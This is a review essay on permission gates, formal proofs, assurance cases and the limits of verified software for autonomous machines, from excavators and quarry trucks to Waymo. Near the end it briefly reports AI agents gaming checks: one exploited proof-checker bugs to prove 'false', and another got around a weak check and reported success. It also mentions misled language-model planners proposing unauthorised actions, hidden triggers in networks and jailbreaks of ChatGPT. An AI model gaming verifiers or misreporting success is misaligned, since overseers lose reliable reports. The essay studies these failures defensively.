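With supervision, no soil reached the site if the operator closed it before dumping began. If dumping had already begun, the planned stop cut the largest spill from 1.23 to 0.33 cubic metres, or to 0.51 without curling the bucket.

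Freezing in place spilled less soil but put much more strain on the machine. When the excavator froze mid-swing, its swing drive ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds and its upper body swung back by almost 25 degrees. The better response probably depends on whether the closed site or the space around the excavator matters more.

Supervision cannot eliminate the spill, because some soil is already in the air when the site closes. Taken literally, the authority formula is then false, since no current grant covers that soil. The monitor could avoid this at the truck's 18:00 deadline by braking a few seconds early, but not for a revocation, because nobody knows in advance when one will come. A designer can only limit how long the machine continues after a revocation and how much it does in that time.

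### Limits of the excavator study

All of this took place in simulation, with an excavator whose tracks stayed still. The researchers wrote the attack cases themselves, so the score of zero in 552 shows that the gateway handles the problems they anticipated.

The checks on motion are weaker than proofs. The program tests each planned stop at 41 points against limits on the joints, hydraulic cylinders and acceleration. A motion that broke a limit between two of these points could pass.

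The simulation also paused the excavator while the computer computed the stop, which typically took 142 milliseconds. A real excavator would keep moving and dumping during that time, so the largest spill would probably exceed 0.33 cubic metres. The proposition also needs an upper limit for *δ*, and 142 milliseconds is only a typical time. Computing a stop in advance and keeping it up to date might help, much as the Black-Box Simplex guard always has an escape plan that it has already checked.

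### Machine-checked proofs about permission

Two other works from 2026 include computer-checked proofs. Both concern software agents, so they are more relevant to the logic of permission than to motion.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, a rule that at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact action at the moment it takes effect. A justification includes a grant that is still in force, the facts the grant depends on, a match with the action itself, any steps that had to come first, and a permitted way of carrying the action out.

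The word "complete" prevents a gate from combining parts of different grants. Suppose grant 3 lets the quarry truck use the north road as shown on version 7 of the site map. After a blast, the surveyors issue version 8. The dispatcher issues grant 4 for the new map, then revokes it because there are rocks on the road. Nobody remembers to revoke grant 3. If the gate checks separately whether any grant is live and whether any grant refers to the current map, both checks pass, because grant 3 is live and grant 4 refers to version 8. The truck would then be allowed through without a live permission for the road as it is now.

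In symbols, the rule requires

∃*J* ∀*s* ok(*J*, *s*), and not merely ∀*s* ∃*J* ok(*J*, *s*).

That is, a single justification *J* must satisfy every condition *s*. Using a different justification for each condition is not enough.

Santos-Grueiro proved properties of this rule in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The main theorem shows that, for any sequence of revocations and other changes, every action in the log had a complete justification when it took effect. It assumes that every action goes through the protected component, and that checking and acting form one indivisible step. The Lean code contains 139 theorems, including 20 counterexamples that show the limits of a check or an assumption. One counterexample shows that an unauthorised action can get through if the component relies on a check made before a revocation.

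The proofs do not show that the policy lists every relevant fact, that the Python programs follow the model, or that the system recovers correctly from a crash. They also assume that the cryptography works. *Agenra* (2026) narrows the gap between model and code for another permission gate by running the checking code in Lean itself, although its designers still have to trust the Python code that passes requests to it.

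The theorem is hard to apply to a truck mainly because it assumes an indivisible step. A database can check a permission and change a record in one step, but a truck needs minutes to drive along a road. The theorem could cover the release of each command, and something like the excavator's supervisor would have to cover the motion that follows.

Another of the theorems applies when one computer holds the approvals and another carries out the action, as with a dispatcher's office and a truck. The office can issue a reservation that is good for one action within *τ* seconds. If each clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the action takes effect at most

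*τ* + 2*ε*

seconds after the office issues the reservation. Within that window the reservation remains usable even if the dispatcher revokes the grant behind it. With a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the truck could still start an action 10.2 seconds after the office issued the reservation. A shorter window reduces this delay but makes legitimate work fail more often. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, with sixteen workers sharing a program, almost no action finished within a window of 100 milliseconds.

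### A fault that testing found

The larger of the two developments is a company's work on its own product, a system for running AI workflows. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) reports 454 theorems checked in Rocq, another proof checker. The central theorem is that no program run through the product's governance layer, including one that never ends, affects the outside world without a prior check.

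The central theorem proves less than this may suggest. McCann's definition uses a yes-or-no flag, and a program may affect the outside world only while the flag is on. Any check turns the flag on, whatever its result, and nothing turns it off again. By this definition, a program that made one check, ignored a refusal and then affected the outside world without restriction would count as safe. The product's design prevents this by running checks before every effect and not proceeding after a refusal. A separate theorem also shows that a refused request has no outside effect.

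McCann then compared the product with a specification proved in Rocq by giving both the same random requests. Their results differed on the 188th, a request to run a command, which the specification allowed and the product refused. One part of the product used the name "compute.exec" for the necessary permission, while the list of permissions contained only "compute.code.execute". The ordinary tests had missed the mismatch because each part worked on its own. After a small fix, the results matched on more than 70,000 random inputs.

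Testing found the fault. The proofs alone could not have found it, because they concern the model and the fault was in the product, but they gave the tests reliable correct answers to compare against. It is unclear how closely the product now follows the proofs. McCann writes in one place that the code making the decisions comes directly from the Rocq development, and in another that the company has not extracted Rocq code into the language the product runs on.

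The model would also need changes before it could be used for a truck. When the governance layer refuses a request, the modelled program loops forever and does nothing else. That is harmless in an office workflow, but a truck that receives no further commands may keep rolling. McCann acknowledges that the model does not cover continuous control loops.

### Signed missions for robots

Chepuri and Srivastava address the hospital problem with a signed mission. Software turns the operator's request into a form that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the numerical limits and the expiry time. A language model may help to fill in the form, but the form takes effect only after the operator confirms it and signs it cryptographically. A permission gate then compares each action the planner proposes with the signed form, and a separate safety gate checks whether the action is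 physically safe. The robot acts only if both gates accept the action.

If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission for Station 103. The planner can suggest the change but cannot make it.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove by hand that the gate accepts only actions within the signed mission, unless someone forges a signature or finds two missions with the same fingerprint. They also prove that a mission signed for one robot does not work on another, and that nobody can reuse a finished mission. These proofs assume that the gate correctly checks whether an action falls within the mission, so they cover the cryptography better than the program code. They also assume that the robot's estimate of its location is correct. If the robot mistakes Room 103 for Room 101, the gate will approve a delivery to the wrong room.

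In 240 trials, two language models received misleading information that conflicted with the signed mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of its 120. The gate rejected all 109. This supports keeping authority outside the planner, since the gate worked equally well with the model that was misled more often. In a separate small test, the gate also accepted all seven legitimate actions. The trials used symbolic actions, with no robot or physical simulator.

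The most useful result may come from a mistake in an early run. A robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission did not include that condition. The planner proposed returning early, and the gate accepted the action because the mission as written allowed it. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

### Whether the grant was right

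The battery case shows that a permission gate cannot check whether the human decisions it enforces are correct. Chepuri and Srivastava note that if an operator confirms the wrong destination, or permits more objects than the task needs, the gate will still enforce that mission. Similarly, the monitor in *Agenra* checks that a reviewer's approval exists and marks it as used, but does not check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

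In at least two of Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories, the approval screen left out part of the command, so the user had no fair chance to judge what they were approving. Showing the full command would fix this, though a reviewer could still misunderstand it.

The planner can also influence the grant before anyone signs it. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, argue that checks on actions do not govern which options a person sees or how the system describes them. In the quarry, the fleet program might offer the dispatcher two permitted routes and leave out a third that the dispatcher would have preferred. Either choice produces a valid grant, and the gate lets the truck go. In tests on financial decisions, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz used a system that takes control of the list of options away from the agent, which reduced the agent's influence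 on the outcome but did not remove it.

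## Third view: keep a safety argument current, with proofs as part of the evidence

Each proof in the first two views depends on conditions it does not establish, such as working brakes or a correctly signed mission. Engineers who hold the third view think no proof or guard is enough by itself, because somebody still has to show that these conditions are all true at once and stay true. They do this in an assurance case, which combines proofs with test results and field records.

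*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to include an argument for why the design and tests together made a system safe. Since the 1990s, engineers have usually arranged the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence at the end of every branch.

### An argument that a stop works

Suppose the quarry wants to claim that an authorised stop always works, meaning that the truck meets the interruptibility requirement with its six-second limit. With made-up test results, a first version of the case might look like this:

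| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stop command gets through within 0.5 seconds | Field rate: 3,000 commands, none late or lost | The radio link stays as good as it was | A new spoil heap blocks the signal |
| The software then orders full braking within 0.1 seconds and refuses to drive until an authorised resume | Proof: a model checker found no violation | The program on the truck matches the model | A maintenance laptop can also send drive commands |
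| Full braking slows the truck by at least 2 metres per second every second | Test: 50 stops on a test track | The ground is as dry as the track was | Wet clay halves the braking |

The times still add up to 5.6 seconds, but the case is incomplete. The 5 seconds of braking depend on a top speed of 36 kilometres an hour, which nothing in the table establishes. There is also no evidence that the truck stays where it stopped, and a loaded truck on a slope might roll. The engineers need two more claims, one about the speed limiter and one about the parking brake.

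Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. In many existing cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. The stricter rule makes gaps like the missing parking brake easier to notice. If nobody can close a gap, it has to be acknowledged in the case. During development, an engineer can mark a gap with an unsupported claim that something is missing, and this claim stays visible until somebody deals with the gap.

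The three kinds of evidence support different kinds of claim. The proof covers every run of the model, but the field record cannot show that a stop command always works. If one command in 1,000 failed, a series of 3,000 would still have no failures about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore good evidence that fewer than one command in 1,000 fails, but not that none does. If the quarry orders ten stops a day, a rate of one in 1,000 means a failed stop every hundred days on average.

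### Looking for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn part of the case. Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak for the claim, for example because all the brake tests took place on dry ground. Others, such as a record of a truck sliding past its stopping point on clay, contradict the claim directly.

To judge whether evidence is worth anything, they suggest asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is:

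( P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*) ) / ( P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*) )

Suppose the claim is that the brakes are strong enough on every surface in the quarry, and only wet clay is in doubt. The truck would pass the dry tests with a probability of perhaps 0.99 whether or not the claim is true, so the measure is zero and the 50 stops provide no evidence about wet clay. A test on wet clay might have a pass probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, so its measure would be 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting numbers on most evidence. They think rough ratings such as "low" and "high" give much of the benefit, because choosing one makes the engineer consider the opposite of the claim.

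*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models, explains that once somebody finds a defeater, the team gathers evidence that either refutes or confirms the doubt. If the doubt is confirmed, the team has to change the argument or the system. In the quarry, a survey might refute the doubt about the spoil heap. If the heap does block the signal, the maker could change the truck so that it brakes whenever the radio goes silent. The case is complete only when the team has refuted every known doubt or accepted it as a residual one.

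Somebody still has to identify the doubts, or defeaters. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, note that engineers have no structured way to search for them, and sort defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories that others can reuse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, including the event that would trigger it, how to monitor it and what risk remains.

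### Keeping the argument current

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products that the vehicle-safety engineer Philip Koopman helped write, also relies on a safety case. It lists claims that the maker should support, but *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) notes that it does not prescribe a design process. For the claim that a vehicle senses its surroundings well enough, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the maker must state at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there.

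The standard also requires the maker to keep checking the case after release. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that makers must choose measurements that show whether the case is still valid, and must act when a measurement crosses its limit. The truck, for example, could record its deceleration at every emergency stop. If it slows at 1.5 metres per second squared in one stop instead of 2, the claims about the brakes and about stopping are both in doubt again.

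The quarry does not have to park the fleet while mechanics look for the cause. The stopping-time formula holds for any speed and any braking rate, so the quarry can work out how far to narrow the truck's permitted use. A stop within *T* seconds requires

*v* ≤ *b*(*T* − *p* − *d*) = 1.5 × (6 − 0.1 − 0.5) = 8.1 metres per second,

or about 29 kilometres an hour. The truck can work at that speed until new tests restore the original claim. This is a good reason to put a proof inside an assurance case: a measurement replaces the assumption that failed, and nobody has to redo the proof.

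An indicator can also fail without anyone noticing. A gentle stop shows low deceleration even with perfect brakes, so the truck should count only stops at full braking. In a quiet month there may be none. To catch such failures, Ratiu and colleagues propose a second set of indicators to check whether the first set is working as expected. The quarry might track how many full-braking stops each truck has recorded on wet ground.

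Some software changes its own configuration while it runs, too quickly for people to revise the safety argument by hand. Radu Calinescu and colleagues designed a method called ENTRUST for such systems. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes how ENTRUST gathers evidence for the program that makes the changes and for each change that program decides on, and combines the two in an assurance case. The method assumes that the rest of the system and its requirements are correct. For the truck, it would therefore not cover the brakes or whether six seconds is the right limit.

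### A continuous-assurance framework

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework that covers the whole life of a machine. Michael Fisher and his co-author Louise Dennis have also worked on verifying agents, and that work belongs to the first view, so the two views are at least partly compatible.

The framework has three stages. Before release, engineers verify a model and build the assurance case from the results, marking each claim that will need checking in operation. During operation, monitors check the assumptions and reopen a claim when an assumption fails or the claim's confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. After a change to the system, engineers classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain and renew the evidence where necessary.

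The case study is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It must stay on its route, avoid forbidden zones and end the mission if its battery runs low. A supervising program slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold ("caution") and halts it at a higher one ("emergency retrieval").

Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled the robot twice. They first modelled its software in RoboChart, a language for robot controllers, and used the model checker FDR4 to show that, across 209 states, the supervising program never gets stuck and always responds the same way to the same inputs. They then used another model checker, PRISM, to calculate probabilities, such as how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden zone. Another tool, PRISM2GSN, reruns PRISM whenever an engineer saves a changed requirement and rewrites the matching part of the assurance case.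 Engineers still have to link the FDR4 results to the case by hand.

The forbidden zones are an example of bounded authority. In the model, the robot has a 1 per cent chance of straying into a forbidden zone on each of four moves, so at most 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent, of missions end there. This result depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, which is an assumption. Field data would have to replace it before the result could support a claim about a real robot.

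A written requirement can also differ from the formula that the model checker receives. One requirement is that the robot always enters caution mode when radiation reaches warning level. The formula beside it requires instead that, at some point in the mission, the robot is certain to be in caution mode while radiation is at warning level. A robot that entered caution mode at the first warning and ignored the second would satisfy this formula. Even a perfect controller would probably fail it, because the robot never meets raised radiation in most of the model's missions. Automatic links keep a formula and a claim up to date with each other, but somebody still has to check that they mean the same thing.

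The design's handling of interruptibility is debatable. To prevent unsafe overrides, the supervising program ignores the operator's commands in caution mode, even though the robot is still moving. The ignored commands include speed requests, so an operator apparently could not use one to halt the robot.

Abeywickrama and colleagues carried out only the first stage, on models of an illustrative robot, and left the monitors, the confidence scores, the analysis of changes and learned components to future work. The study is therefore evidence that tools can generate part of an assurance case from verification results, but not that a claim would reopen in time on a working machine. The paper also cites a literature review that found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error.

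### The UN driving rules

Regulators have nevertheless adopted much of this approach for road vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. The manufacturer must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. After release, it must monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for later oversight.

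UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that developed the rules, told the forum that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules do not appear to require formal proof. The methods that UN News lists are simulation, track tests and real-road trials. A manufacturer could presumably offer a proof as evidence in its safety case, but UNECE's summaries do not mention proofs.

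According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the working group has listed deactivation, in-service monitoring and the safety case itself among the provisions that need amendment or improvement. Deactivation is the part of the rules closest to interruptibility. The working group also lists remote assistance as a subject that the first version does not address.

The rules' term for a safe state is "mitigated risk condition". Under a proposed text for the accompanying guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. According to the same text, the rules do not specify how the vehicle gets there, so it could stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive to the nearest parking space. In April, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment from an engineering standards body, pointed out that the draft did not require a report when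 a vehicle stopped successfully but in an unsafe place. If that is still so, a car that stops in a fast lane could meet the definition of a safe state without triggering any of the reports meant to keep the safety case accurate.

The main regulation, No. 185, is not yet law, although UN News expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft and gives the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The forum also approved a companion text. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, had asked for public comment on that text to help decide how it might affect American rules.

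### Waymo and the closed freeways

Field evidence recently led Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, to narrow its operating domain in California. The company began offering passengers freeway trips there in November 2025. In May 2026 some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and it paused freeway rides. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that a recall notice in June described more than a dozen such incursions. Waymo made changes and began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

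On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. A DMV spokesman called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

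The restriction follows the pattern that supporters of the third view recommend. The DMV did not restrict Waymo's city service, since the evidence concerned freeways. Before the DMV lifts the restriction, Waymo must show that its corrections work and that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

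The case concerns authority as much as safety. A construction closure withdraws permission to use a stretch of road, and a police officer who holds back traffic is giving an order. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, which answers the safety concern but not the one about authority.

Waymo also cites its crash record. It reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. The difference is 841 crashes, which implies roughly 185 for Waymo's cars and about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse.

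An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

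This is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than people do, but it hardly bears on the DMV's complaint. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways, and the crash figures exclude incursions that end without a collision. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer also cautions that the software keeps changing, so the cars that drove many of those miles may differ from those on the road now. In an assurance case, the crash record and the incursions would support or defeat separate claims, and a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on the other.

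### Arguing towards a decision already made

Critics object that an assurance case can rationalise a decision already made. The people who write it usually work for the maker, who wants to sell the machine. They choose the evidence, and a long document full of favourable facts can look convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some people consider confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence in favour of what one already believes, to be endemic in such cases. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that UL 4600 also lets whoever creates the safety case decide what "safe" means in it.

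Bloomfield and Rushby reply that outside reviewers help but usually arrive late and only occasionally, so the method itself has to counter the bias. This is one purpose of searching for defeaters and of asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. They also suggest building a counter-case, a full argument that the system is not safe, to see how strong it can be. *Understanding* (2026) describes defeaters as a way to resist "forced coherence", in which everything appears to fit because somebody has made it fit. It also finds that Assurance 2.0 needs further work on when to adjust an argument and when to abandon it.

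The reply is only partly convincing, because the same team may write the case, the counter-case and the list of doubts. If that team wants to release the truck, it can complete every step without taking any of them seriously. It has less freedom with evidence that it cannot reinterpret afterwards. A proof tool rejects an invalid step whatever result the team wants, although the team still chooses what to prove.

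Limits fixed in advance help in the same way. Suppose a truck records weak braking in a rainy week when the quarry is behind on its deliveries. Somebody will suggest that the sensor is faulty, and may be right. If the quarry agreed beforehand that any such reading lowers the speed limit to 29 kilometres an hour, the trucks slow down while the mechanics investigate. Without that agreement, the trucks will probably keep their speed until somebody proves the brakes are weak.

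Outside oversight is not enough either. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving after the incidents in May, and the company took corrective action, but only more driving on open freeways showed that the corrections had not worked.

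## The sceptical view: a proof covers a model, and the record of verified software in use

In the first three views, proofs carry some weight, either alone or as one branch of a safety argument. Sceptics think engineers give proofs too much weight.

### A program and the machine that runs it

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that deduction alone cannot establish how a program will run on a computer, which is a physical process. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". For example, someone may prove that the truck's stop routine always orders full braking, but the order travels as a current in a wire, and a cracked joint can interrupt it.

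The verification researcher Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies by pointing to how well mathematics describes the physical world. Fetzer's argument also seems to apply equally to testing. A thousand successful test stops do not logically guarantee the next one, yet nobody concludes that testing brakes is pointless. A narrower claim survives. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) states that a proof about a model carries over to a deployed system only if the system can do nothing that the model cannot, and that only observation can support that condition. Few people on either side would deny this, but they disagree about how large the gap between model and system is.

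Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the gap between the model a proof covers and the real world is very large for AI systems in the physical world. Formal verification needs a complete set of rules, and nobody has one for physics, chemistry and biology at the scale where machines interact with people. Even with the rules, engineers would have to measure the starting conditions in enough detail to apply them. Dickson gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would reach the ground intact. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

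In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds separates four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof can connect the specification to the implementation. To prove something about real outcomes, engineers must also add a model of the world and show that it matches the world. He thinks this only moves the problem, and he would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports verification as one method among several but objects to inflated claims for it.

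### The reply from Guaranteed Safe AI

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds were both criticising a proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The proposal would require developers of powerful AI systems to supply a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

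*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, accepts that the model is not the world but argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be right even though it does not predict the temperature. Similarly, "the brakes slow the truck by at least 1 metre per second every second" is true on both dry rock and the wet slope, so a proof that uses it covers both, but requires a lower speed limit. Nobody can predict people exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model allow a set of behaviours and the verifier cover every one. For example, the model might allow a person on foot in the quarry to walk in any direction at up to two metres per second.

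The guarantee can also be a probability. A proof might establish that the chance of harm is at most 1 per cent, and doubts about the model can enter the figure. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the quarry's model is wrong about at most one haul in 10,000. Over 100 hauls, the property holds with a probability of at least 0.99. Over 10,000 hauls, which is 500 days at 20 a day, the bound falls to 0.37. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewing the approval, and this falling bound is one reason to do so. But no proof supplies ε, so somebody has to estimate it from experience, which supports much of Hatfield-Dodds's point.

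Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that people can at least see those assumptions in a written model. This is a fair answer, because an engineer who writes "at least 2 metres per second squared" gives the mechanics a number to check.

They also think testing works less well when somebody is trying to cause a failure. A clean test result means that the testers found nothing, and an attacker may be better at searching. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. An attacker can even hide a trigger in a trained network so that finding it would require breaking a cipher. Even without an attacker, a good road record can go out of date, because other drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. The argument about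 attackers is strong for governance properties, since a thief with a dispatcher's key is an attacker, and accident statistics are weak evidence of how the truck would respond to one.

Their historical example is that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This supports the use of models, but it gives less support to formal proof, because bridge engineers mostly rely on calculation with generous margins instead.

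In the reply, the co-author also accepts that the approach suits problems with solid science behind them but is poorly suited to those that depend on what individual people do. The truck's stopping distance is therefore a good candidate, unlike whether a tired dispatcher presses the button in time.

Neither side's argument shows how often the assumptions behind a proof fail in practice. For ordinary software, researchers have gone looking.

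### Random tests of eleven compilers

Almost every proof about source code has a compiler in its trusted base. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of tests on eleven compilers for C, the language of most operating systems. The researchers' tool, Csmith, writes random programs that each print a number. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong. The method needs programs with exactly one correct result, so Csmith must avoid the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined.

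"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, including several compilers that engineers routinely use for safety-critical embedded systems. One version of GCC compiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true. If a compiler made the same error in the truck's speed check, the check would give wrong answers even though the proof about the source code was valid.

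One of the eleven compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Many of the bugs in the other compilers were in the middle end, the stage that rewrites a program to make it faster, including 49 of 79 in GCC and 75 of 202 in LLVM. Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's middle end after about six years of processor time.

They did find six cases of wrong code from CompCert's front end, the then unverified stage that reads the source program. Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, and the description left out this limit, so CompCert generated numbers that did not fit. The assembler, another program in the chain, rejected them. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to part of the front end.

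This is unusually good evidence for verification, because the same tests ran on verified and unverified compilers. But Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, which control software uses routinely.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, as a quarry would need to if it stored its list of grants on more than one server. The researchers spent over eight months reading the code and testing it with a program that dropped, repeated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail.

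They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the short stretches of unverified code that connect the proved part to the network and the disk, or in the resources this code relies on. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message once, but the real network sometimes repeated a message, which let an old value overwrite a newer one. Verdi cleared its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A truck's log with this fault could lose its authorisation records in the same crash that investigators want to explain. Another Verdi server crashed inside code generated from a verified program, because a list had grown too long for the available memory. The proof covered the result of the calculation but not the memory it used.

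Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's server correctly ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behaviour by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug because, as they understood the guarantee, it did not cover repeated requests. If the truck's specification had the same gap, a program could pass verification even if a grant for one load, delivered twice, allowed two loads.

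The last three were in verification tools. The worst was in IronFleet's build program, which misread the prover's output when the prover crashed and reported success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The developers' release contained mismatched libraries that made the prover crash.

The researchers searched specifically for errors in the protocols, the difficult logic by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four mature unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in every system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. But they give a plausible reason for the difference, which is that a verified component can break a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake,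 in the specification or the tools, hides it.

### What researchers found in 2026

More recent results are mostly similar. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of use of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library included in Firefox and Linux. The developers twice had to correct a specification. Most of the other bugs were in about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, rather than in the 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

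Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also maintains a younger library called libcrux. He wrote in February that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), last revised in June, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are in the verified specifications and proofs, and include a wrong constant and a false proof. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but also found that the two projects differed greatly in how well they documented what their proofs covered.

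In April, a programmer set an AI agent to attack lean-zip, a file-compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports 105 million test runs with no memory errors in the verified code. But the agent found a way to crash an unverified part that reads archive files. It also found a serious memory error in the software that every Lean program needs to run.

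The tool bugs in the 2017 study were all outside the core reasoning, but Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each proof, has had faults too. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* describes four errors that AI tools helped to find and that Lean's developers have fixed. An OpenAI agent used one of them to construct two separate proofs of "false", from which anything follows. It is unclear how much such errors matter. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes many bugs in verification tools, but its author doubts that they are very dangerous in practice. An honest engineer is unlikely to accidentally produce a false proof of exactly the theorem she wants. The risk is greater when an AI agent writes the proofs and gets credit for finishing them. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success.

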